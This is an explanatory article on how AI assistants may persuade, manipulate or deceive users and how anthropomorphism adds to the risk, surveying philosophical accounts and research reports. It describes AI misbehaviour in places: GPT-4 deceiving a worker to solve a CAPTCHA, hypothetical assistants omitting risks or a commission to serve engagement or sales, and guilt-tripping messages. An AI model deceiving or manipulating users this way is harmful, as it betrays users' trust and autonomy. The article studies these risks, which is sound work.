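# Manipulation, persuasion and anthropomorphism as risks of AI assistants

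## Assistants, persuasion, manipulation and anthropomorphism defined

An AI assistant is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language and carries out tasks for them. Early examples such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa respond to simple spoken commands. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini came later and handle a far wider range of requests. People use these newer assistants to look things up, draft letters and plan their weeks, and some also use them for medical or financial advice, help with a relationship, or company. These conversations can change what users believe and do.

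Research on the resulting risks covers three phenomena. Persuasion is communication that aims to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation has the same aim but works by bypassing or damaging the person's capacity to reason. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something that is not human. A single message from an assistant can involve all three, so they are easy to confuse.

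Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues. Most of them work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and Google builds such systems.

### What an AI assistant is

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, in one or more fields, in line with the user's expectations. By "agent" they mean only a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, with some independence, towards a goal. The user sets the goal, and the assistant has discretion only over how to reach it. For example, when a user asks for a restaurant table that evening, the assistant asks about cuisine and location, checks the user's calendar, searches the web, offers options and fills in the form on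 the restaurant's website. None of this requires beliefs or desires, and Gabriel and colleagues do not claim that assistants have psychological states.

Two features of the definition matter for questions about influence. First, it is functional, meaning that it depends on what the developers intend the system to do. An assistant that sends an email its user never expected is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. Second, it is morally neutral, since it does not require an assistant to be good for anybody. A system that misleads its user therefore still counts as an assistant. Defining assistants as systems that promote the user's well-being would have excluded the harmful ones from the discussion.

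Older voice assistants sounded personable because designers wrote their jokes and stock replies by hand. Newer ones are built on large language models, which learn how to speak in two stages. In the first, developers train a model on a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, to predict the next word. After "Someone opened the", for instance, "door" is more likely than "chair". The trained model outputs a probability for each possible next word, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats. People wrote most of the text, so a model that predicts it well also reproduces the way people talk about themselves. According to an analysis cited by Gabriel and colleagues, a fifth of the dialogues in collections commonly used for training referred to behaviour that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as crying at a film.

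After this stage, a model only continues text. The second stage, post-training, makes it behave like an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good conversations. They also collect people's ratings of its replies, train a separate "reward model" to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. This last procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a variant, an AI model judges the replies using a written set of rules.

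Post-training can make a model more or less human-like. Developers commonly use it to make models deny being human or sentient, though this sometimes fails. Training for other qualities, such as helpfulness, can also unintentionally add human-like habits. Deliberate design choices, such as giving an assistant a name or a voice, add to its human-likeness too.

### Five modes of influence

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish five ways an assistant might change a user's beliefs or behaviour: rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. They consider these distinctions useful, though the categories may overlap. They define each category in morally neutral terms, leaving open whether a given case is wrong.

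Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh. For example, an assistant explains that exercise improves cardiovascular health, and the user takes up running. This is usually unobjectionable because it treats the user as competent to decide, but sound reasons can still lead someone into harm. The report also draws on the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi's argument about choices that change a person's values, such as becoming a parent. Even a good argument for or against such a choice may intrude on the person's right to find out for themselves who they will become.

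Manipulation typically bypasses a person's reasoning by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and insecurities. For example, a fitness app might show a user who worries about their body a pop-up reading "keep working out to make sure you're date ready". A developer may intend this, but it can also arise unintentionally when training rewards a system for a goal such as time spent in the app. Manipulation is often covert, but not every definition requires it to be, and philosophers dispute the concept's exact limits.

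Deception means aiming to make someone believe something false. In a test of an early version of GPT-4, the model generated reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and a human worker then solved a CAPTCHA for it. Aim is the difficult part of the definition. Language models often produce plausible falsehoods that users may well believe, but a false statement looks more like an error than a lie if nothing steered it towards creating a false belief. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that assistants can literally intend to deceive, though they note that researchers can define "intention" in terms of a system's behaviour and so apply the word to machines. They describe the GPT-4 episode as deception in one chapter and as manipulation in another, which suggests that the two categories overlap.

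Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. For example, an assistant would be coercing a user if it threatened to publish their private messages unless they kept their subscription. People generally know when they are being coerced, whereas much manipulation and deception depends on their not knowing.

Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. For example, an online casino's AI system might detect that a likely gambling addict is about to leave the site and offer them a free bet. The victim doesn't have to end up worse off. If a traveller charges someone dying of thirst in a desert an extortionate price for water, both are better off than without the sale, but the traveller still exploits the buyer.

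The word "persuasion" has a narrow and a broad sense. Gabriel and colleagues use it narrowly, describing modes of influence other than rational persuasion as "non-persuasive". In the broad sense, persuasion covers any communication that aims to change beliefs or behaviour, by fair or unfair means, so manipulation is one form of it. The broad sense is more practical for reading experiments. A study that finds that people changed their minds after talking to a chatbot has shown persuasion in the broad sense, but further evidence is needed to establish whether the chatbot gave good reasons, made things up or exploited people's fears.

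### Why people see human qualities in machines

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the standard psychological account of anthropomorphism, defining it as the tendency to imbue the real or imagined behaviour of nonhuman agents with humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. The tendency is common, but some people do it more than others, and the same person may do it with a car but never with a kettle. The theory attributes this variation to three causes.

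One is knowledge, termed "elicited agent knowledge". People know more about human beings than about any other kind of agent. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, divides this knowledge into a person's direct experience of being human and what they have learned about humans in general. When people need to interpret how something behaves, their knowledge of humans comes to mind most easily, and small cues are enough to trigger it. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's work. An assistant provides a much richer cue than a pair of eyes because it holds a conversation.

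Another cause is "effectance motivation", the wish to explain and predict what an agent will do. Treating something as if it had intentions is a quick way to make sense of it. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested this in five studies. Anthropomorphism rose when people were made more motivated to understand an agent, for instance by making it seem less predictable. Assistants probably have the same effect, because their replies vary from one occasion to the next and very few users know how the system produces them.

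The remaining cause is the desire for company, or "sociality motivation". On this theory, people who lack connection with other humans are quicker to find it in things. Gabriel and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which participants whom the experimenters had made more aware of their loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like. If the effect carries over to assistants, the users most inclined to see one as a companion will often be those with the fewest people to talk to.

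The theory and its early tests predate chatbots that run on large language models, and they concern gadgets, robots, pets and gods. The three causes plausibly apply more strongly to a system that talks, but this is an inference from the theory, and the early studies did not measure it.

People often use "anthropomorphic" to describe both a machine and how an observer interprets it. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, separate the two for robots. They define humanlikeness as the degree to which a robot's design includes elements meant to mimic human traits, and anthropomorphism as an observer's attribution of human traits to the robot. They imagine a robot with eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened and another that it is being polite, while an engineer who knows that the eyes are there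 for effect may attribute nothing human to it.

Human-like design and the attribution of human qualities can therefore occur without each other. People may feel nothing toward a human-like robot, and they may read moods into a plain machine whose makers never intended it. In an evaluation, a user's report of having met "someone" is thus evidence about the user's interpretation, and only indirectly about the design.

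The scheme doesn't quite fit language models because it ties humanlikeness to the designer's intention. An assistant may talk about feelings because of its training text, even if no designer chose this, and users get the same words either way.

### One assistant, three messages

Persuasion is an activity in which a person or system produces a message intended to change another person. Manipulation is a form of persuasion, and usually a wrongful one. Gabriel and colleagues define it neutrally, but hold that it fails to respect the user's autonomy, regardless of any harm that follows. Anthropomorphism is a perception in the user and has no aim. A user who thinks an assistant has moods has not necessarily been influenced by anyone.

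The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a catalogue entry on the Google report, has one item on assistants manipulating users to benefit developers or third parties and a separate item on users unduly anthropomorphising assistants. It therefore describes manipulation as something the assistant does and anthropomorphism as something the user does.

Seeing an assistant as humanlike can still make a user easier to influence. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) argue in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing an agent as humanlike has implications for whether it can exert social influence. Gabriel and colleagues describe a more specific route through trust and emotional attachment. A user who feels close to an assistant may tell it more and defer to it more, and anyone who wants to manipulate that user can exploit both the disclosures and the deference. Experiments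 are needed to show how much difference this makes in practice.

Gabriel and colleagues use a fitness assistant as an example of manipulation. This example shows how the categories apply if the assistant's behaviour changes over time. Suppose a user has started to train every day. The assistant advises two rest days a week and presents evidence that rest reduces injuries, with sources the user can check. This is rational persuasion, because the assistant tries to change the user's behaviour by giving reasons that the user can examine and reject.

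Now suppose that the developer retrains the assistant to maximise engagement, measured by how often the user opens the app. Rest days lower engagement, so the assistant stops mentioning them. When the user asks about a sore knee, it suggests a new routine and leaves out the risks of overtraining. This is manipulation even if everything the assistant says is true, because the user is deciding without the most important fact, and the omission serves the developer at the user's expense. If the omission is also meant to make the user believe that daily training is safe, it is deception too. Even if the user rests anyway and comes to no harm, the assistant has still tried to influence the user's decision by undermining their reasoning.

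Then the user skips a few days and gets a message: "I feel lonely when you're not around." Gabriel and colleagues list this sentence as an example of an anthropomorphic feature, under expressions of dependence on the user. It is anthropomorphic because it prompts the user to see the assistant as a being that can miss someone. It may also be manipulative. Even if the assistant were lonely, that would be no evidence about whether the user's knee can take another workout. But the message can make the user feel guilty for staying away, and the report counts guilt-tripping among the forms of emotional pressure that bypass a person's deliberation.

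The wording of the message does not reveal whether it involves manipulation, anthropomorphism or both. The model may have produced the sentence only because people often wrote similar things in its training text. In that case the message contains a human-like cue, and the user may respond to it, but it is hard to identify anything that aims to bring the user back. The case for manipulation is much stronger if the developer scripted the line to win back lapsed users, or if training strengthened it because users who saw it returned. Manipulation and anthropomorphism can also occur separately. If a user laughs at the scripted line, someone has tried to manipulate them, but they have not anthropomorphised the assistant. Another user may anthropomorphise an assistant without being manipulated, for example by feeling sure that it is lonely when it has displayed only a step count.

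Gabriel and colleagues argue that a user who leaves too much deliberation to a trusted assistant loses some autonomy, even if neither the system nor its developers meant to steer them. On this view, the unscripted loneliness message can still be harmful, because the user may go back to training on a bad knee out of a sense of responsibility for a need that does not exist.

The classification also affects what a remedy would have to do. Deleting the loneliness message removes one cue for anthropomorphism but leaves the engagement target in place. An assistant with that target can still omit the risks of overtraining, even if it writes impersonally.

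## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

An assistant can mislead a user while saying only true things. Suppose someone who lives beside a river asks an assistant to compare two home insurance policies, and the company that runs the assistant earns a commission on one of them. The assistant correctly reports that this policy costs less, has better customer ratings and pays claims faster. It does not mention the commission or that the policy excludes floods. The user reads the comparison carefully and buys the policy.

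*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised March 2026), separates the question of how to tell which influences are manipulative from the question of whether and why those influences are wrong. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer to either.

### Bypassing reason

Very little everyday manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, although people commonly think it does. A person who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip has usually thought about the decision, often more than they wanted to. The common idea does fit subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without considering whether to. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power.

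*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) draws on a wider account of manipulation from Blumenthal-Barby's 2012 work in bioethics. On this account, some manipulation bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness, and some counters reason by stirring up emotions or desires that the person notices but that go against their considered judgement. This covers guilt trips, but it may also cover a lot of harmless behaviour. Graphic images of the dangers of smoking may give a smoker no new information, and a smart suit at a job interview is poor evidence of what someone is like at work. Both influence people by something other than reasons, yet few people would call either manipulative. One could count fitting emotions as part of reason, but deciding which emotional appeals are fair is nearly the same problem as deciding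 which are manipulative.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to deliberate so that the person fails to respond properly to the reasons they have. This fits the insurance buyer, who thought carefully and made the sensible choice given the facts supplied. On a strict bypassing account, the assistant did not manipulate the buyer, because the buyer did reason. Renzo's account still needs a standard for which reasons count, because what is good for a person, what is moral and what makes sense given their beliefs can all differ.

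### Hidden influence

Other accounts define manipulation by its secrecy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert here if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

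Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), rejects this view but explains its appeal. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, so secrecy would clearly distinguish manipulation from them. The view also explains why people worry about online services, which know a lot about their users and influence them in ways that users rarely see. AI researchers still use the idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that discloses manipulation to users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. The insurance assistant fits this definition.

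Some manipulation is completely open, however. In an example Klenk borrows from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. In another example, from Moti Gorin, an employee tries to make a rival for promotion, a recovering alcoholic, start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he doesn't hide his intentions.

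A defender could reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But Janice knows what her father wants, just as parents know what a teenager who nags for a phone wants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a different reply. It argues that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Janice is a problem for this reply too, because she could still have gone to New York, so nobody coerced her.

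Secrecy is therefore a better warning sign of manipulation than a definition of it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly argues that more covertness means more manipulation on average, but that relying on covertness as a measure sometimes backfires.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care. He gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to deceive anyone, but they choose the story without caring whether it gives anyone a reason to believe or do anything.

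This account covers open manipulation. The man who pushes drinks on his colleague hides nothing, and he does not care whether she has any reason to drink. The insurance assistant also counts as manipulative, because the commission determined which facts the user saw.

Janice's father is harder to classify. As Barnhill describes him, he thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents, so he may believe he is showing her a real reason to stay at home. If he is sincere, he does not seem indifferent, yet he still seems manipulative. The job interview is also hard to classify, since people choose the suit to make a good impression, whether or not it tells the employer anything.

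### Faulty mental states

Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. In 1996 he argued that a belief should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the decision, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he tricks Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. In the insurance case, everything the user believes about the policy may be true, but they are attending to price and speed when they should be thinking about floods.

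Nagging is the difficult case for this account. A parent who buys a phone to stop a child's nagging may have no false beliefs and no inappropriate emotions. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, responds that people who give in to pressure make a different kind of mistake by acting against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. On this view, all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Cohen (2025), in *The concept and ethics of manipulation*, questions whether pressure works this way. The parent may have sensibly decided that a quiet evening was worth the money.

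Supporters of this approach also disagree about how to decide whether an argument or emotion is faulty. Some go by what the manipulator thinks, so a person who sincerely passes on a bad argument is not manipulating anyone. Others go by whether the argument or emotion really is faulty. On the first view, an AI can manipulate people only if it has opinions about which arguments are bad.

Cohen concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. He thinks the word covers influences that resemble, to varying degrees, operating a person like a machine. Typical features include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects and departing from what people expect in the situation. The insurance comparison has at least the last three.

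The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is also sceptical about a precise definition of manipulation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that an approximate one is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. In a 2025 book, he proposes a legal right against manipulation and applies it to AI, deepfakes and "sludge", meaning deliberate efforts to make an action harder than it needs to be. An approximate definition may be enough for a law aimed at flagrant cases, but developers also have to judge borderline replies, and whether those count as manipulation can depend on which account they use.

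### Two variations on the insurance case

Suppose the assistant tells the user about the commission but still leaves out the flood exclusion. It is harder to call the influence hidden, since the user knows why the assistant might favour one policy, although they still don't know what it left out. On Noggle's account little has changed, because the user is still paying attention to the wrong things. Partial disclosure can even add to the problem, since it can mislead the user about the assistant's aims, as Gabriel and colleagues point out.

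Now suppose the assistant discloses nothing, but the favoured policy is the better one for the user, who lives on a hill. The user ends up with true beliefs and attends to the right things, so there is little to object to on a faulty-state account. On Klenk's account this is still manipulation, because the assistant would have made the same selection for anyone. His account is more useful for judging a system that talks to thousands of people, because the same comparison will eventually reach someone who lives by a river, for whom the favoured policy may not be the better one.

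The company might answer that every comparison leaves something out. People make a similar defense of "nudges", which are subtle arrangements of choices meant to improve decisions. They point out that a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defense with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who takes advantage of the crowding to knock a job rival out of the door. Likewise, the need to select facts does not justify selecting them to earn a commission.

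### Manipulation without a manipulator

Several definitions of manipulation require intent, and a language model may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. An assistant selling insurance might fail to mention a policy's flood exclusion for different reasons. If the company told it to omit the exclusion, people are the manipulators and the assistant is their tool. If the model omitted it once by chance, the omission is an error. But the company may instead have trained the model to increase sales, and training may have reinforced such omissions because they sold policies, even though nobody asked for or noticed them.

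Whether this trained-in omission is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. In their work on manipulation that designers do not intend, Carroll and colleagues examine four possible elements of a definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a causal diagram of the system's actions, the things those actions affect, and the reward. If a path runs from an action to the reward through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs. In the insurance case, the comparison affects what the user believes, the belief affects the purchase, and the purchase produces the reward. A system may never learn to act on such an incentive, so finding one does not prove manipulation. A model can also learn manipulative habits without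 this incentive, by imitating its training text.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not refer to consciousness. One possible test is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects, for example whether the assistant would learn to mention the flood exclusion if omitting it no longer raised sales. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. But a definition of manipulation that did not require intent would include flukes, such as a harmful and covert action that a system tries once while exploring at random during training.

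Covertness and harm are also hard to establish. People may misunderstand how a system influences them, and asking whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes. To judge harm, researchers must estimate how a person would have changed anyway and decide which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid that decision by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a tutoring system that chooses maths exercises to change what students believe would count as manipulative.

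Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation. They conclude that nobody can yet rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it, and that precautions are probably justified.

Human examples suggest that manipulation does not require a conscious plan. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that it can be enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it. Some philosophers still hold that only beings with intentions can manipulate in the full sense, and that technology does so only in a looser sense. Others attribute a technology's manipulation to designers who took too little care.

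It seems reasonable to call the omission manipulation, because the model learned it in training for its effect on buyers and will repeat it with the next buyer. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post that discusses recommender systems and generative AI, also focuses on non-accidental influence. Calling the model manipulative does not mean it is to blame, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems.

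On Klenk's account, almost everything written by a model that has only learned to predict text might count as manipulation, because such a model is indifferent to anyone's reasons. The account is more plausible for AI if indifference means that something other than the user's reasons, such as sales, shaped the reply.

### Manipulation as a kind of persuasion

The report by Gabriel and colleagues treats manipulation as a category alongside rational persuasion, deception, coercion and exploitation. El-Sayed and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that report, instead divide influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation, and then divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion.

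El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

These conditions concern methods and likely effects, so a model can meet them without intending anything. Akbulut and colleagues build on this work, but they describe manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's ability to reason, which again raises the problem of intent.

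Whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or a separate category affects how people describe mixed messages. A fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and also shame a client about their body. If manipulation is a kind of persuasion, the coach is persuading the client by both fair and unfair means. If it is separate, people describing the message have to split it up or decide which part matters more.

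Akbulut and colleagues measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, and they call the result "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments may have caused some of the change. Readers who contrast persuasion with manipulation could wrongly conclude from this name that the model used only fair means.

El-Sayed and colleagues look at the mechanisms by which a system persuades, because treating all persuasion as the problem would also suppress good advice. They rate deception, lack of transparency, and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting and fearmongering as the riskiest. Anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, and changes to how a choice is presented come next, followed by personalisation. A single reply can involve mechanisms from different levels. Omitting the flood exclusion is "cherry-picking", which they list under the presentation of choices, whereas hiding the commission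 is a lack of transparency. They say the ranking is "not an exact science" and use it only to decide which mechanisms to address first.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm that results from persuasion and harm in the process itself. If the river floods and the insurer refuses to pay, the user suffers an outcome harm. The process harm is the damage to the user's autonomy or reasoning, and it occurs even if the river never floods. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. The EU AI Act focuses on outcomes and bans certain manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

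Suppose the user spots the missing flood cover and buys the other policy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say the assistant did not succeed in manipulating the user. Akbulut and colleagues hold that an attempt can harm people regardless of its impact. This user reasoned well, so it is clearer to say that the attempt wronged them than that it harmed them. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", using a bad one as readily as a good one if it works. People can object to such treatment even when it fails, just as they can object to a lie they never believed. If the model has no intentions, their complaint is against the company that trained and deployed it.

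A good outcome does not remove what is wrong with manipulation. Someone might use guilt to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner. This may be justified, but an honest method would have been better if one was available. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so manipulation does not deprive them of autonomy. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Cohen thinks it is not even typically bad, because small manipulations ease social life, for example by calming someone's insecurities. These arguments are more convincing for flirtation and tact than for the insurance assistant. The user asked the assistant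 for a comparison and relied on the answer being honest, so even Gibert could object if people have a right to honest advice in that situation.

### When rational persuasion harms or oversteps

El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can lead to bad outcomes. Good reasons might convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal when they have no way of knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient. An assistant might give a user sound reasons to eat a healthier diet, and the user might then develop an eating disorder.

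Their further claim that rational persuasion involves no process harm is more doubtful. They acknowledge that arguments in a language or technical vocabulary the listener cannot understand are closer to disguised manipulation. Akhlaghi's objection to advice on life-changing choices is a deeper challenge because it applies even to arguments the user fully understands. People deciding whether to have a child cannot know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and an assistant that argues well for one answer may interfere with their finding out for themselves.

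Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this could limit what assistants may advise, how they should present it, and whether the user must have asked. Whether the user asked is probably the most important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide alone and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This person oversteps without manipulating anyone, and an assistant that repeatedly raised the question of children could do the same. But if a user asks for the considerations on both sides, an assistant that held some back to avoid influencing the decision would leave out facts the user needs.

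## The case that conversation creates new vulnerabilities

Researchers disagree about why the influence of AI assistants might be dangerous. Some think assistants mostly worsen weaknesses that advertisers and con artists already exploit. Others mostly blame how companies train and sell these systems. Still others think conversation itself makes people vulnerable to machines in new ways.

Gabriel and colleagues defend the third view in their chapter on influence. They argue that conversation lets machines use some forms of influence that used to require another person. A friend can earn someone's trust over months, notice that a remark has hurt, and choose the next one accordingly. A billboard cannot do any of this, but a conversational assistant can at least imitate it. Gabriel and colleagues say that such influence could happen "in theory", and much of the evidence they cite comes from studies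 of people persuading people.

### What "new" could mean

A new vulnerability could involve a new mechanism, meaning a psychological process that neither people nor machines could previously use to influence someone. To show that one exists, researchers would have to find an effect of talking to an assistant that doesn't occur when a person says the same things or when people read them on a page.

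Conversation could also create a new vulnerability by combining old mechanisms. Advertisements reach millions of people, doctors know their patients' secrets, and friends have our trust, but an assistant might have all of these advantages at once. This argument depends on the advantages having a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. An experiment could test that by independently varying how warm an assistant is, how much it knows about the user and whether it can reply.

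Finally, the claim could mean that the influencer is new, because machines have started to use methods that people have always used on each other. This would be wrong if those methods failed once people knew a machine was using them, for instance if flattery stopped working when people knew that software had written it. Early results are mixed. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, found that people are drawn to a chatbot that shares their traits even when they know it is artificial. But Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI beat human partners at building closeness only when it was labelled as human.

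### Seven mechanisms of influence

Gabriel and colleagues list seven mechanisms through which an assistant might influence its users. Most of them benefit from conversation without needing it.

People are more likely to believe someone who seems trustworthy and to accept claims from someone who seems to have knowledge or authority. Conversation can strengthen both effects, though neither requires it, since people also trust newspapers and defer to encyclopedias. Repeated friendly exchanges make an assistant familiar, and an assistant that can write like a doctor or a lawyer may seem to know more than it does.

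Shopping sites personalise their recommendations without conversation, by recording what people click on and buy. But people tell an assistant things that clicks rarely reveal, such as why they are thinking of leaving a job, so conversation probably helps personalisation a great deal.

An online casino's software can identify likely addicts from their betting patterns and cursor movements, so the casino can exploit their vulnerability with free bets without any dialogue. An assistant might instead learn about a user's anxiety or low self-esteem because the user described it.

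False information can spread through a leaflet as easily as through a chat, but an assistant can also respond to a user's doubt with another falsehood that fits it. Lack of transparency, meaning that the system hides its aims, is also possible without conversation, as when a search page ranks paid results first without saying so. In a conversation the user can at least ask the system about its aims. An honest answer would expose them, but a false one might leave the user more confident than before.

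Emotional pressure comes closest to needing conversation. Some kinds work without it, as when a charity's poster makes people feel guilty or a pop-up plays on worries about their bodies. But gaslighting needs an exchange, because to make someone doubt their own memory or judgement, a manipulator has to know what the person thinks happened, contradict it, and keep contradicting it when the person objects. A guilt trip that answers each of the person's excuses needs one too.

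People have long gaslit and guilt-tripped each other, however, so even these mechanisms are not new. The list better supports the claim that the influencer is new. It also lends some support to the claim that the combination is new, because a single assistant could use all seven mechanisms on the same user.

A shopping experiment is also evidence against the idea that conversation persuades people through a new mechanism. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that moving sponsored products from a search page into a chat had far less effect than having the chatbot promote them. But the promotion happened in a chat, so this comparison cannot show how well the same sales pitch would have worked elsewhere.

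### From human-like cues to manipulation

The other part of the argument is that human-like cues lead users to trust and grow attached to an assistant, which makes them easier to manipulate. Gabriel and colleagues group these cues into three categories.

| Type of cue | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | Using "I" and "my"; mentioning a personal history, feelings, opinions, needs or physical activities; claiming to be human or to belong to a human group | "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger" |
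| Relational | Expressing feelings for the user; naming a relationship; claiming to be similar; recalling what the user said; expressing dependence | "You're my best friend" |
| Outward | A human-like face, avatar, voice, movement or name; an appearance that suggests a human identity group | Alexa's name, or a robot with a realistic face |

People associate these features with human-likeness, but Gabriel and colleagues do not claim that each is harmful in itself. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's nut allergy displays a relational cue that the user will probably welcome.

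Language may be a powerful cue of agency even without additions such as a name or avatar. According to a blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, studies of infants who cannot yet speak often find that the ability to communicate is a better signal of agency than physical resemblance to typical agents. If adults respond the same way, removing these additions would leave one of an assistant's strongest cues in place.

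Human-like cues can lead users to trust an assistant and become attached to it. In experiments from the 1990s, people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, despite knowing they were machines. Later studies of voice assistants linked realistic voices to greater emotional trust. Some users who felt affection for their assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. Gabriel and colleagues think developers should be wary of encouraging trust based on closeness, because a user can feel close to an assistant whose advice is bad.

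Trust then leads to disclosure. Users of human-like systems report revealing things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative, and sympathetic replies can draw out more. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* describes a study of people who use Replika, a companion chatbot. Users who saw it as human-like, and as having a mind of its own rather than a script, more readily exchanged confidences with it. *Tool or Companion?* points out that the user discloses personal matters to a system that is neither vulnerable nor accountable.

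Trust also leads to deference. A user may adopt the opinions of an AI companion they love or leave decisions to it entirely. Anyone who wants to manipulate this user through the companion has both the user's personal information and their willingness to listen.

An assistant can harm a user even if nobody wants to manipulate them. Suppose a user complains about a quarrel with a sister, and the assistant replies that people deserve to be free of those who drain them, as many sympathetic texts do. This would be a platitude from a stranger, but a user who trusts the assistant more than anyone else might stop calling the sister, and would then have lost some autonomy even if this is not manipulation.

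The evidence for individual steps comes from separate studies of robots, voice assistants and companion chatbots, so the people who become attached in one study may not be the ones who defer in another. Some findings suggest that human-like cues can have the opposite effect. Gabriel and colleagues cite research in which human-like robots in healthcare made people feel ashamed, which could make them less willing to share important information. The argument would fail if researchers added human-like cues while keeping the advice the same, and found that users liked the assistant more but neither told it more nor followed its advice more often.

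If the chain holds, it supports the claim that the combination is new, because the same system wins the user's trust, collects their confidences and gives them advice. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues write in *All Too Human?* that human-like design results in "new kinds of risk", but also that its effects are often benign. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) for *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Iason Gabriel called anthropomorphism a "gateway question". He noted that users who trust an agent are also trusting the company behind it, and that their emotional entanglement can be hard to undo. He also said that preliminary evidence did not show close bonds with Replika to be necessarily harmful.

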